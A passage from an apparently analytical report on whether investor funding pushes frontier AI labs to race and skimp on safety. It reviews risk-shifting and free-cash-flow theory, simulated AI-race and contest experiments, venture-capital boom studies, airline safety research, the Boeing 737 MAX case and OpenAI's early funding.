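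If the owners have 100 in cash, a careful release leaves them with 90 after they repay the debt. A rushed release would leave them with 200 if it succeeded, but if it failed, all their cash would go to the lenders. Rushing is therefore worth 60 on average, so they choose the careful release. In this example, the owners need about 57 in cash before care becomes the better choice, so a small cushion would not change their decision.

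The result changes if a successful rush brings in 2,000 instead of 200.

| Revenue from a successful rush | Lab's cash | Owners' payoff from care | Owners' expected payoff from rushing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Rush |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 60 | Care |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 570 | Rush |
| 2,000 | 100 | 90 | 600 | Rush |

With cash of 100, the owners prefer care only while a successful rush is worth less than 300. Above that, rushing has a higher expected value for the company as a whole, so even a lab with no debt would rush. Cash removes the desperation of a lab close to failure, but a large enough prize still makes rushing worthwhile. The cushion view is therefore most plausible for ordinary product launches and least plausible for releases that a lab thinks could decide who builds AGI. Those are also the releases where carelessness could do the most harm.

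Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders can anticipate all this. A lender who thinks the penniless lab will rush would expect to recover 30, not 90, and would pay less for its debt. The owners bear that loss, so they have a reason to accept loan conditions that rule out the gamble. But to protect lenders completely, the conditions would have to cover most of what the firm does. Lenders to an AI lab would also have to distinguish a careful release from a rushed one, which is hard even for specialists. Risk-shifting is therefore most likely when a lab gets into trouble after it has borrowed.

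### Who bears the loss at a frontier lab

Start-up labs have raised much of their money by selling shares, but they also have obligations similar to the example's debt of 100. A lab with a long contract for computing power has to pay for it whether or not the next model sells. Venture investors also commonly hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold at a low price. A founder in that position has much the same incentives as the indebted owner, even if the company has never borrowed.

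The people harmed by a failed release may also be outsiders who never agreed to any terms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines this problem for AI developers. A firm with too few assets to compensate its victims is "judgment-proof" and has too little reason to prevent accidents. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. By Mint's figures, Anthropic had more than five times that much cash in mid-2026, before its other obligations. This money makes legal liability a stronger deterrent, provided that courts would hold the lab responsible, but much less so for a catastrophe that cost trillions.

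A firm that fails also loses its future profits, so its owners have more reason to keep it alive. Trout reports a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which this motive can make a firm either more or less careful. If the main threat to the firm is a huge bill for an accident, it may take even more care than a firm with unlimited assets would. If the main threat is poor sales, it takes less care, because spending on precautions makes bankruptcy more likely. A lab's high valuation could therefore encourage caution, because the lab would have more to lose in an accident, but only if it feared accidents more than falling behind.

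Evans and Gilpatric assume that most profit outcomes cluster around a single middle value. Trout notes that a major product launch may instead be either a great success or a failure, in which case a firm's care need not rise steadily as it gets richer. Frontier labs probably fit the launch case better. Trout cites studies of other industries in which financially weak firms had less safe products or more workplace injuries, but concludes that other distortions, such as competition for market share and overconfidence, matter more for frontier AI developers than being judgment-proof.

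### Spare cash and the next round

Protection from failure can also shield managers from pressure by investors. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers should return this money to shareholders, but they often prefer to spend it, because a larger company gives them more power and usually higher pay. A company that funds its own projects also avoids the scrutiny that comes with raising money.

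Jensen's main case is the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. In 1984, when the industry needed to shrink, the ten largest oil companies together had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring for oil, although estimates of the value of what the industry found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses in retailing, mining and office equipment, with poor results. Jensen's remedy is debt, because regular payments take cash away from managers. Jensen and Meckling had warned that debt tempts owners to gamble with the lenders' money. That is a conflict between owners and lenders, whereas Jensen's concern here is managers who waste the owners' money, so debt can have both effects.

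By this definition, a start-up lab that spends more than it earns has no free cash flow. Jensen's theory fits large technology companies better, since they can pay for AI with profits from older businesses. But a start-up that has just raised enough money for several years is in a similar position to those companies until it needs more. Its managers may build more data centres than they can use well, or start a training run because they can afford it. This would speed up AI development even without a rival, so it supports the driver view's claim about speed, although it is not racing in the strict sense.

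Spending that shareholders consider wasteful may be good for safety. A founder who wants to spend an extra year on testing can do so more easily when investors have little power over the company, though under Jensen's theory that year would be another example of managers pleasing themselves. Spare cash lets managers follow their own preferences, whether they prefer caution or being first. Jensen also assumes that good projects eventually run out. Founders who expect AGI to be worth trillions may never think they have reached that point, and outsiders can't easily prove them wrong.

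Jensen makes an exception for fast-growing companies that have good projects but no free cash flow. They have to return regularly to the financial markets, where investors can judge the managers and their plans. Venture investors can make the same judgment by staging their funding, releasing each round only if the company has reached a milestone such as a revenue target or a working product. Even without a formal milestone, founders know roughly what the next investors will want to see. Staging limits waste, but it can put a lab under pressure while it still has plenty of cash.

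Suppose the next funding round is worth 300 to a lab's founders. They have a 40% chance of reaching the milestone in time if they work carefully and a 70% chance if they rush. If they rush, they expect to lose 50 later through accidents or a damaged reputation. If missing the milestone means no further funding, rushing raises their expected payoff from funding by 30% of 300, or 90, which is more than the expected loss. If they could miss it and still raise money a year later on terms worth 250, rushing would add only 30% of the difference, or 15, so they would work carefully.

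Existing cash helps in the second case because it keeps the lab running for the extra year. It helps much less if investors would take the missed milestone as a sign that the lab had lost the race, or if the lab has promised to buy far more computing power than it can pay for without them. Tying money to a milestone would reward care rather than speed if the milestone were an independent safety test. OpenAI's liquid funds could last two years or more without a new round, but the pressure on it also depends on what its next investors will ask for.

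## Experiments with people in simulated races and contests

Race models and contest theory assume that people work out their best strategy and follow it, and experiments can test whether they do. Experimenters can also decide how much money each player gets, which avoids the problem that investors pick the labs that are already fastest. One recent experiment simulates an AI race but gives all its players the same resources. Several older ones vary players' money but don't involve AI or safety, so the link between money and safety has to be inferred from both kinds together.

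### A two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, randomly paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. Against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

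The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who finished level split the prize. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

If both players always chose Safe, each could expect 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect 5.4. At the two higher risks, two Unsafe players would therefore both gain by switching to Safe together, but either would lose by switching alone.

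Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict their behaviour in the race. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%, and taste for risk had no significant effect.

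The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people played. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A simple comparison with either of the other groups is barely significant (p = 0.049), and it treats paired players as independent, although they were reacting to each other. Regressions that account for the pairing find no significant difference. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

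### The rival's last move and the players' positions

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not predicted. These exploratory findings need replication, because with enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The table gives the main coefficients from four regressions. A positive coefficient means players were more likely to choose Unsafe.

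| Regression | Rival's last choice was Unsafe | Each step ahead | Extra effect of each step ahead if own last choice was Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors simply added | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) | not included |
| Factors can interact | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | 0.448 (p = 0.016) |
| The same, with first-round choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |
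| Preregistered mixed model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |

Players' clearest tendency was to follow their rivals. In the first regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the mixed model, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe, the coefficient is much smaller and falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

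The evidence on position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the regressions with interaction terms, the position coefficient applies to rounds after both players chose Safe. In those rounds, the third regression found that a player one step behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than a player who was level. The effect isn't significant when the regression leaves out the first-round choice. After rounds in which a player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17 per step, so players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. If fear of falling behind is the right explanation, it appears mainly after both players have chosen Safe.

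The game also makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of their willingness to take risks. An Unsafe choice gains exactly half a step over a Safe one, so a lead always comes from having chosen Unsafe more often, never from better researchers or more chips. People inclined to take risks will therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. This may be why the effect of position is statistically significant only in the regression that includes the first-round choice, a rough measure of willingness to take risks.

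Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary wealth, so their results bear only indirectly on the three views. If position drives risk-taking, money matters only because it changes who is ahead. An investment that brings a trailing lab level with the leader might make it more careful, while the same sum given to the leader might make the trailing lab more reckless. The driver view would then be right about some investments and the cushion view about others. If labs also copy each other's carelessness, as the players seem to have done, funding one careless lab could affect safety at labs that received no money from the investor.

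People chose Unsafe more than half the time for a £2 prize and without any investors, which gives some support to the financing view. But the researchers supplied the prize, and no group played without a rival. Some players may have chosen Unsafe only because it paid more in every round.

### Bigger budgets

In the experiments that do vary how much money players have, players bid for a prize and pay their bids whether or not they win. In most of them, a player's chance of winning equals their share of all the bids, so outspending a rival helps but doesn't guarantee victory. Players who care only about their expected earnings should bid the same amount whatever their budget, as long as they can afford it.

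Price and Sheremeta (2011), in *Endowment Effects in Contests*, gave 96 undergraduates the same amount of money either round by round or as a lump sum. Groups of four bid for a prize of 120 francs, an experimental currency, over 30 rounds, five of which counted towards their pay. Half the students received 120 francs each round, and the others received five rounds' worth, 600 francs, at the start. Nobody could bid more than 120 in a round. In theory, each player should have bid 22.5. Those paid by the round bid 42.8 on average, and those with the lump sum bid 52.2, or 22% more (p = 0.03). The gap persisted in the last 15 rounds.

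The two groups were equally rich, so the difference between them came from how the money arrived. The result therefore bears more directly on staged funding than on arguments about rich companies, although Price and Sheremeta connect it with Jensen's theory that managers waste spare cash. A founder who raises several years' money at once may spend it more freely than one who receives it in instalments.

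At the end of the session, the students could bid for a prize worth nothing. Almost half of them bid something, and a fifth bid more than 30 francs ($0.50). Students who bid more for the worthless prize also tended to have bid more in the main contest. Under the financing view, founders similarly want to win for reasons other than money.

*The effects of conflict budget on the intensity of conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2020) tested how the size of bidders' budgets affects their bids. Students in groups of three bid for a prize of 180 tokens over 25 rounds, each with a budget of 90, 180 or 540 tokens a round. The predicted bid was 40 tokens at every budget. Average bids were 46.4 tokens with the small budget, 69.5 with the medium one and 45.9 with the large one. Doubling the small budget therefore raised bids by 50%, and tripling the medium one lowered them by 34% (p < 0.0001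 for both). Part of the increase occurred because the small budget capped bids at 90 tokens, and 29% of bids with the medium budget were above that.

To find out why bids fell, Baik and colleagues gave a fourth group the medium budget and a single payment of 360 tokens that they could not use for bidding. These students bid 46.6 on average, almost the same as those with the large budget. Bids probably fell because a prize matters less to people who already have plenty of money. If so, attitudes to risk should help predict bids, but the students' choices among gambles did not predict them.

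This experiment comes closest of those described here to supporting the cushion view, since players with more than enough money competed less hard. But even the students with the small budget got new money every round, so none was close to failure. The players also had no safety measures to spend money on, and lowering a bid did not make it safer.

### Where the effect levels off

Chowdhury and Moffatt (2016), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed 39 results from 30 studies. They compared how far average bids exceeded the theoretical prediction with the ratio of budget to prize. Overbidding was greatest when the budget was about 1.46 times the prize (confidence interval 1.18 to 1.73). They estimate that raising the budget from half the prize to the whole prize, the same increase as between the small and medium budgets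 in the experiment by Baik and colleagues, raises bids by about 58% of the predicted bid.

The fall at higher budgets is less certain. Among results where the budget was at least as large as the prize, the downward slope is not significant on its own (p = 0.274), and Chowdhury and Moffatt accept that bids may level off instead. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found the same curve after allowing for cultural differences between countries. Because they used the same data, their result is a check on the method, not independent confirmation. They warn that the data fall short of best practice for such analyses, partly because many of the original studies don't report how precise their averages are.

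Larger budgets therefore seem to raise spending when budgets are small compared with the prize, but not once they are well above it. Frontier labs are probably still in the first situation if they think the prize is AGI. By mid-2026, Anthropic had raised a total of less than half a percent of the potential market in its prospectus. A large technology company competing only for a lead in ordinary AI products could be closer to the second situation. Even then, it might not ease off as the students did, because a company has less reason than a person to care less about an extra dollar as it gets richer.

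### Limits on spending between unequal rivals

*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested Che and Gale's prediction about spending caps in all-pay auctions with students in Bonn. One player in each pair valued the prize at 180 and the other at 60. Some pairs had a cap of 200, too high to matter, and others had a mild cap of 53 or a strict cap of 29. The theory predicts total spending of 40 with either of the higher caps and 58 with the strict one.

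Actual total bids averaged 45.7 without an effective cap, 52.8 with the mild cap and 45.4 with the strict one, and none of the differences was significant. But the strict cap raised the weaker player's average bid from 12.4 to 20.2 and lowered the stronger player's from 33.3 to 25.2 (p < 0.01 for both). With only six independent groups for each cap, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in the total. Taken at face value, the results suggest that a funding boom that lifts a tight limit would shift spending from the weaker lab to the stronger one without making the race much more expensive.

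Without an effective cap, the weaker players in Bonn mostly bid little or nothing, whereas trailing players in the simulated AI race may have taken more risks. These findings are compatible because bidding cost money, while choosing Unsafe paid more. A lab that fell behind could both give up on the largest training runs and skip tests to release its models sooner. In that case, its spending would not reliably show how careless it was.

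### From players to frontier labs

The stakes in these experiments were a few pounds, dollars or euros, so the pleasure of winning may have counted for more than it would in a decision worth billions. The players were students or online participants who decided alone, without a board, engineers or a regulator to restrain them. Their contests lasted no more than an hour or two, whereas a lab has years to build a reputation for caution or learn whether it can trust a rival.

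The harm in the AI race was also private. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who started with Safe and then copied an always-Unsafe rival would finish half a step behind but could expect 16.6 units, compared with 11.8 for the winner, because the loser avoided the setback. In the race models of Gan and Tan, a catastrophe hits every lab, so coming second offers no protection. Shared harm would remove this reason to stay behind, but it might also make players more careful if they worried about hurting others.

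None of the players had investors. Their money was a gift, and nobody expected a return on it, set them milestones or could refuse them more funding. The budget experiments can therefore show how people behave when they have more to spend, but not how they behave when their funders want them to win. Testing that would require a race in which players could buy either speed or safety and their next payment depended on their position.

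## Studies of other industries: funding booms, financial weakness and safety

Real companies, unlike the players in the experiments, have investors to satisfy. Economists have studied whether funding booms cause innovation and whether financially weak companies become less safe. To separate the effect of money from investors' preference for the most promising companies, they look for funding that arrived for unrelated reasons, or follow the same company through good years and bad. None of these studies documents racing in the strict sense.

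### A rule change that freed pension money

Venture capital funds raise money from large investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buy shares in young companies. In 1979 the US Labor Department changed a rule, which allowed pension funds to make big venture investments, and venture investment then rose sharply. Venture capital usually flows to industries where new technology already looks promising, so patents could rise alongside funding even if the funding didn't cause the increase. Because the rule change is unlikely to have coincided with a technical breakthrough, an increase in patents that followed the new money is better evidence that the money helped to cause it.

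Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, used this change to study twenty US industries over three decades. They also looked at patents per dollar of research and development (R&D), which removes much of the influence of technological breakthroughs because a breakthrough should attract corporate research as well as venture capital. They found significantly more patenting in industries where venture capital had increased. Venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate R&D between 1983 and 1992, but by their estimate it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. A dollar of venture capital was therefore about three times as effective at producing patents as a dollar of corporate R&D, according to a passage from the paper quoted by SSTI, an American non-profit organisation.

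The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Venture Capital Spurs Innovation*, a summary of the research published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gives 15% for almost the same years. Venture-backed companies might also simply patent more of what they invent, so Kortum and Lerner examined 530 companies in one Massachusetts county to check. NBER reports that the venture-backed companies also did better on other indicators of innovation, such as how often later patents cited theirs.

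This is evidence against the idea that capital only follows opportunity. It doesn't show whether each company did more research or more companies entered, because either can increase an industry's patents. It also leaves open whether large companies would have made the same inventions a few years later without the pension funds, and the financing view requires only that someone would have.

### Research budgets in the 1990s boom

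*Financing Innovation and Growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) examines R&D spending by individual American high-technology companies. These companies funded R&D from cash flow and by issuing shares, both of which were volatile. Brown and colleagues estimated how R&D responded to each source, using models in which a company's current R&D also depends on its past R&D. They found significant effects for young companies but not for mature ones. The effects for young companies were large enough for shifts in the supply of finance to explain most of the R&D boom of the 1990s.

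Good prospects might lead a company both to issue shares and to do more research, even if it could have paid for the research anyway. If that explained the result, some of the same pattern should appear among mature companies, which faced many of the same new technologies. But their research didn't depend on new money, presumably because they already had enough. Comparing young and mature companies still provides weaker evidence than a change in the law would, since young companies choose when to issue shares and may be quicker to pursue new opportunities. Other studies of internal cash and R&D have had mixed results, and several found a weak link at most.

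If the same is true of AI, a funding shortage would slow OpenAI and Anthropic much more than Google, which has the profits of a mature company. The driver view would then be right about the start-ups' speed, but if Google carried on as before, the financing view could still be right about the speed of the industry as a whole.

The kind of capital may matter too. In a study of law, stock markets and innovation, Brown, Martinsson and Petersen found that credit market development had no effect on R&D and only a modest effect on fixed investment, such as buildings and machines. Access to share capital mattered more, especially for risky and intangible investments that are hard to finance with debt. A lender can't seize a research programme as it could a data centre, so if share buyers lost interest in AGI, labs might still be able to borrow for some of their buildings and chips but struggle to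 pay for research.

### Higher prices for the same shares

When venture funds have more money to invest, they may bid against each other for the same companies instead of financing new activity. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals*, found that when more money flowed into venture funds, the funds paid higher prices for new investments, even after controlling for the companies' characteristics and stock market prices. The inflows appeared unrelated to whether the companies eventually succeeded, which suggests that the funds were competing for a limited number of good investments.

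This effect is on price alone. Suppose a lab wants to raise $10 billion. Its existing owners give up 10% of the company if investors value it at $90 billion before the sale, but only 5% if they value it at $190 billion. The lab can buy the same number of chips in both cases, so a higher valuation is not evidence of a faster race. The price could still influence the race indirectly, because the lab might decide to sell the full 10% and spend about twice as much, or the higher valuation might motivate its founders to move faster. Gompers and Lerner's result is a reason not to treat the hundreds of billions in AI valuations as money the labs have received to spend.

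### What venture funds buy in a boom

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) asked in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* whether a boom changes which companies get funded. They took 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004 and followed them until the end of 2010. The table compares start-ups first funded in busy quarters with those first funded in quiet ones. A quarter counts as busy if venture funds backed more new companies in it than in the typical quarter of the same period.

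| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first funding | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent over three years (listed companies) | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Fewer of the start-ups funded in busy quarters reached the stock market, but those that did were worth more and had more influential patents. If investors had merely lowered their standards, these survivors should have been worse too. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors in a boom fund riskier and more novel companies, not just worse ones.

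New technology could produce the same pattern by both attracting money and offering riskier projects. To separate the supply of money from the supply of ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amounts that leveraged buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds borrow heavily to buy established, profitable companies, so inventions at start-ups should have little influence on how much they raise. But pension funds and endowments often set one sum for private companies and divide it between buyout and venture funds. When they increase that sum, venture funds get more money even if start-ups are no more promising.

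The results held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the part of venture activity that buyout fundraising predicted. On these estimates, doubling the number of start-ups funded in a quarter would raise each one's chance of failure by about 10 percentage points. Those that reached the stock market would be worth about 38% more, compared with 16% in the simple correlation. In booms, investors also backed younger companies and shared each investment with fewer partners. This fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's explanation that investors are more willing to experiment in a boom because they worry less about whether anyone will fund the next round.

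The method assumes that earlier buyout fundraising affects start-ups' risks only through the supply of venture capital. A long period of low interest rates could violate this assumption by helping buyout funds raise money and then making investors bolder two years later. That matters less here than for the original question, since low interest rates are also a form of abundant capital. The internet bubble is a more serious problem. Without the start-ups first funded from 1998 to 2000, the simple correlation between busy quarters and failure is less than half as strong, although the correlation with value at listing hardly changes.

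The study also estimates how money affects the number of entrants. In its main regression on failure, 10% more buyout fundraising was followed by about 4.6% more newly funded start-ups per quarter. This is the best evidence among these studies that investors' money can add competitors for reasons other than a new opportunity. In both race models with a variable number of firms, more competitors mean more danger. But the typical start-up in the sample raised a few million dollars, and an AI lab needs billions to reach the frontier, so a boom could create hundreds of AI companies without adding one that could overtake OpenAI.

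Start-ups funded in a boom failed more often, whether their investors were experienced or inexperienced. Only the experienced investors' boom-time successes were clearly more valuable than their own successes from quiet times. A boom that brings newcomers into AI investing may therefore fund riskier ventures without producing larger successes. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, review later research and likewise emphasise that booms can change which start-ups get funded and on what terms, independently of the opportunities available.

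"Risk" in this research means the risk that a company fails, with most of the loss falling on its investors. A start-up with a novel idea for making AI safer would count as risky, while a lab with loyal customers and a dangerous model might not. The study supports the claim that cheap money encourages bolder projects, but it can't show whether those projects endanger anyone else.

### Ride-hailing and capital as a weapon

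Investors can also fund a company's efforts to drive out its rivals. In ordinary predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until competitors leave the market, then recovers its losses by charging monopoly prices. In *Venture Predation* (2023), the law professors Matthew Wansley and Samuel Weinstein argue that a start-up's backers can profit even if it never charges monopoly prices, as long as they sell their shares to later investors who expect it to. One of their main examples is Uber.

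Uber and its competitors used investors' money to subsidise fares and drivers' earnings. Passengers and drivers could easily switch apps, so a company that stopped its subsidies risked losing both to a rival that had just raised more. Uber gave up this contest in China in 2016 and sold its local business to Didi, a rival. Each company's fundraising made it harder for the others to do without new money, much like the loop that the driver view describes in AI. Abundant capital and ordinary commercial rewards were apparently enough to sustain the contest. Fear of a rival state and hopes of transforming civilisation had little to do with it.

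The case still can't show how much slower the companies would have grown with patient or scarce capital, since their founders were also ambitious. The money also had different effects from those in AI. Much of what the ride-hailing companies lost went to passengers and drivers as cheap journeys and higher pay, and a price war needn't make anyone drive less carefully. Labs that offer AI below cost may be fighting a similar war for customers, which would speed up adoption more than research. But when a lab raises money to outspend its rivals on training, the money makes AI more capable, and the rivals may respond by shortening their safety tests.

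### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a good test of whether financial weakness makes companies careless, because investigators record almost every accident. Rose (*Profitability and Product Quality*, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Her main measure of financial health was the operating margin, an airline's profit before interest and tax as a share of its revenue. An accident can reduce profits, so she compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin. She also allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, operations in Alaska, and anything that affected every airline in a given year.

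A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. At the rates of the early 1980s, this would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which largely rules out the explanation that some airlines simply have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

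She then divided the airlines by size. The table shows how accidents and incidents would change if the margin fell by ten percentage points. The estimates come from her comparisons of each airline with itself over time. Incidents are hazards that did not lead to death, serious injury or substantial damage, and the incident figures cover only 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| Size of airline | Change in accidents | 95% range for accidents | Change in reported incidents |
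|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +32% | +10% to +59% | +52% |
| Medium | +20% | +6% to +36% | +31% |
| Large | +7% | −4% to +20% | −7% |

Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the six largest airlines, including American, Delta and United. The range in the table is wide enough to include a worrying increase, and the accident data can't establish that large airlines differ from small ones. The incident data do show a clear difference, but careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so a profitable large airline could look less safe because it reports more honestly. A similar problem affects AI, where a lab that tests its models thoroughly will find and disclose more failures than one that tests little.

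Rose suggests several reasons why safety at large airlines might depend less on profits, including that they may find it easier to raise money when profits fall and that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. If access to funding is the reason, leading AI labs that can raise billions should resemble large airlines, as the cushion view predicts. If closer regulation is the reason, they may behave more like small airlines, because labs set most of their own safety standards.

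Profit is also different from cash. A start-up lab can lose money for years as planned and still have ample cash reserves, whereas an airline with a negative margin is usually in trouble. Rose tested a measure closer to cash reserves, working capital, which is a company's short-term assets minus its short-term debts. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital reported fewer incidents, but small and large ones reported more, which Rose finds hard to interpret. Her study therefore supports the claim that falling profits can endanger safety, but not the cushion view's more specific claim that plenty of cash makes a company careful.

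### Close to a target, or close to failure

Later research on airlines found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial performance was much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's performance was above or below its profit goal.

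Madsen's finding contradicts the idea that the weakest companies are the most dangerous. One explanation is that small savings are most tempting when they could decide whether managers reach a target, since managers far above it don't need the savings and those far below can't reach it anyway. Madsen doesn't think managers make this trade consciously. His study has no obvious natural experiment like the change in pension rules, and an airline in deep trouble may also attract more attention from regulators. If he is right, the riskiest time for a lab could be just before a milestone it might barely meet, even if it has years of cash left. This fits the earlier argument about staged funding better than it fits gambling for resurrection.

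Three other studies measured the effects of debt and distress more directly. Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) looked at lost luggage and delays at American airlines. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress, but it was better during bankruptcy than during the distress before it. A bankrupt airline has court protection from its creditors and a reason to win back customers, so greater financial weakness again doesn't always mean lower quality. Customers also notice late flights and lost bags more easily than a skipped safety test, which may never be discovered.

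Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found that workplace injuries increased with a company's debt. Injuries also increased after its cash flow fell and decreased after it rose. This finding is closer to the cushion view than Rose's is, because it concerns the money available to spend on safety. They also used several sources of change in companies' finances, which makes it less likely that bad management explains both the debt and the injuries. Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls tended to be more serious. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, since a cautious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

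These findings apply best to a lab's routine safety work, such as security staffing, monitoring and fixing known faults. A lab short of cash could cut this work just as a factory puts off maintenance. The findings apply less to decisions about releasing a powerful model, where the potential reward may matter more than the lab's budget.

The people at risk also differ. Injured workers and disappointed customers deal with the company directly, so they can demand higher pay or go elsewhere. Rose makes a similar point about airlines, whose passengers, employees and insurers all have reasons to penalise poor safety. If an AI system helps a criminal attack a hospital, the victims may have no connection with the lab. Extra money would then do less to encourage caution, because much of the harm would not reduce the lab's future profits.

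### A rich company in a hurry

Boeing was not short of money when it developed the 737 MAX. In 2010 its rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of a popular airliner. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011, with American Airlines preparing to place a large order with Airbus, Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper.

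The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. In 2020, investigators for the US House transportation committee concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule.

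Boeing made a profit in every year of the aircraft's development and spent billions buying back shares, so it could have afforded a second sensor and more pilot training. The case is a counterexample to any strong form of the cushion view, and it fits Trout's judgement that competition for market share matters more for AI developers than a shortage of assets. It is less clear whether investors were to blame, since the threat came from Airbus, but the buybacks suggest that Boeing also paid close attention to its shareholders. We also can't infer from one famous disaster how often rich companies cut corners, because people don't write reports about the aircraft that wealthy manufacturers delayed and got right.

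Boeing also lost billions of dollars when American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and airlines cancelled orders. Regulators could act because two similar crashes had occurred within five months and investigators knew how to find the cause. Boeing had decades of accident records and good reason to know that relying on a single sensor was dangerous, but it did so anyway. An AI lab has far fewer past failures to learn from, so it may more easily persuade itself that it doesn't need a test it has no time for.

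## Case histories: whether ambition or money came first at the start-up labs

Studies of airlines and young technology companies show how money affects firms that already exist. To find out whether it also created the labs in the AI race, one has to follow them from their first plans, a method political scientists call process tracing. The researcher puts decisions, documents and payments in order of date and checks them against what each explanation predicts at every step. If investors gave founders the ambition to build AGI, that ambition should be missing from documents written before any investor took an interest. If the founders already had it, they should keep pursuing their plans after losing a backer.

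Dates alone settle little, so the most useful evidence comes from moments when a lab lost funding for reasons largely unrelated to its research. Founders also adjust how they describe their motives to suit an audience, such as a donor, a journalist or a court. Private statements therefore deserve more weight than public ones, as do statements that could have harmed the writer's interests.

### OpenAI as a charity

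In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AGI start-up, a year earlier.

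OpenAI did not exist yet, so its investors can't have supplied the idea. The email is weaker evidence of Altman's own motives. Musk was a potential donor who feared Google's work on AI, so Altman had reason to mention Google whatever he wanted himself.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. Musk had urged the others to announce that figure because a smaller one would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", according to an email OpenAI later released. OpenAI received much less than was pledged. By its own count, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

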